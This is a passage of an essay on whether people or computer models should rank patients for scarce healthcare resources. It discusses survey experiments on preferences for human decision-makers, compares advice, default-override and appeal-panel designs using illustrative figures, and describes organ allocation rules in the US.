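If a human decision has value of its own, people should want one even when a program performs equally well. In a February 2024 *PLOS ONE* paper, *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments with British adults.

In one experiment, 300 people rated imaginary centres that decided who should see a specialist first. Half were told that staff ran the centres, and half that a computer program did. Each centre had between one and five stars for avoiding mistakes, avoiding bias, thinking flexibly and showing compassion. When the stars were the same, people rated staff as more appropriate than the program (2.89 against 2.58 on a five-point scale). But a program with four stars for avoiding mistakes and three for everything else scored 3.00, slightly more than staff with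 three stars for everything, who scored 2.90. Extra stars for compassion did not bring the program up to the staff's score.

Another 153 people compared staff and a program directly, on a scale from −3 for staff to +3 for the program. When the two performed equally, the average was −0.24, a small preference for staff. When the program was better at avoiding mistakes and equal on the other qualities, the average rose to +0.33. The effect was much the same when the program was better at avoiding bias or at thinking flexibly. In a final experiment with 310 people, it made no significant difference whether the centres had to follow strict rules or could make their own.

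So people put some value on having a human decide, but a moderate improvement in performance outweighed it. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues' survey on allocating livers points the same way, since people valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency in a decision-maker more than empathy.

However, Rolison and colleagues asked about waiting lists for non-emergency care such as physiotherapy, and people might feel differently about a decision that could kill them. The researchers also told participants how well each centre performed, whereas real patients would have to trust what an agency told them.

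People who prefer human decisions may also see themselves as exceptions. Rolison and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred to be assessed by a doctor even when they knew that a program was as good or better. Those who saw themselves as unusual resisted the program most, and people minded it less when the assessment was for an average person. Part of the apparent wish for human decisions may therefore be a hope that a person would notice something unusual about one's own case. An agency could meet that hope by providing a good way to raise exceptions, without returning the whole ranking to doctors.

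### Advice, defaults and binding rules

An agency can let people depart from a model in several ways:

- **Advice:** doctors see the ranking and then choose as they think best.
- **A default with reasoned override:** the ranking applies unless a doctor or official records a reason for departing from it.
- **A binding rule with appeal:** the ranking applies until a separate panel agrees to an exception.

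The choice between them depends on how many wrong overrides each would allow, how many right ones it would block, and what is at stake. To illustrate with invented figures, take the earlier example, in which doctors who are free to choose make 9 right overrides and 50 wrong ones in 1,000 rankings. Suppose that requiring a written reason would prevent 40 of the wrong overrides and one of the right ones. Suppose also that a panel would allow only 3 wrong overrides but would block 3 of the right ones, because it was too slow or wasn't convinced.

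| | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Net gain if all matter equally | Net gain if a right one does five times as much good as a wrong one does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 9 | 50 | −41 | −5 |
| Default with reasoned override | 8 | 10 | −2 | +30 |
| Binding rule with appeal | 6 | 3 | +3 | +27 |

The panel is best if right and wrong overrides matter equally, but the default is better if missing a real exception is much worse than allowing a false one. Advice is worse than always following the model under either assumption. It would look better if doctors mistook fewer ordinary cases for exceptions, so an agency needs figures from its own hospitals.

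American liver patients have something close to the binding rule. A patient's MELD score sets her priority. Her doctors can't change the score themselves, but if they think it understates her urgency, the hospital can ask the National Liver Review Board, a group of liver specialists from across the country, for a different one. If the board refuses, the hospital can appeal to nine randomly chosen board members, who discuss the case by conference call, according to OPTN.

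Out-of-sequence offers worked more like a default that staff could override, but the reasons they recorded were weak. Staff entered a code when they skipped someone, and according to HRSA the codes include "Operational - OPO" and "Other, specify". A reviewer can't tell from codes like these whether the organ was really about to go to waste. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend replacing staff discretion with a fixed trigger, such as the number of hours an organ has been without a blood supply, combined with other factors. They think that even when the trigger is met, staff should offer the organ to every centre within a set distance, not to one they have picked.

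Organs can be placed quickly while still following the ranking. In January 2026 OPTN's board discussed letting several hospitals consider an organ at the same time once it enters an expedited pathway, with the organ still going to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepts. If ten hospitals each take an hour to answer, asking them all at once takes one hour instead of ten. According to OPTN (2026), the board also considered routine audits and requiring a timestamped electronic record of every offer. These were early proposals. Lynch had argued the previous summer that OPTN should delay further changes to expedited placement until it understood how they would work in a system where so many organisations were already breaking the rules.

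A model can suitably advise a doctor who is deciding whether to refuse a liver for her own patient. A panel should usually have to agree before a patient is moved up the waiting list, because the move may deprive someone else of a liver. When an organ will spoil in a few hours, an agency probably can't do better than a default with a fixed trigger.

Whichever it chooses, the agency should record every override, the model's original ranking, the reason for the change, and what later happened to the patient who moved up and the patient who was passed over. These records won't show how either patient would have fared under the other decision. But after a few hundred cases, the agency could compare groups of similar patients and estimate which kinds of exception helped, which is roughly the count that Meehl wanted. It could then write those exceptions into the rule and stop accepting reasons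 that did no good.
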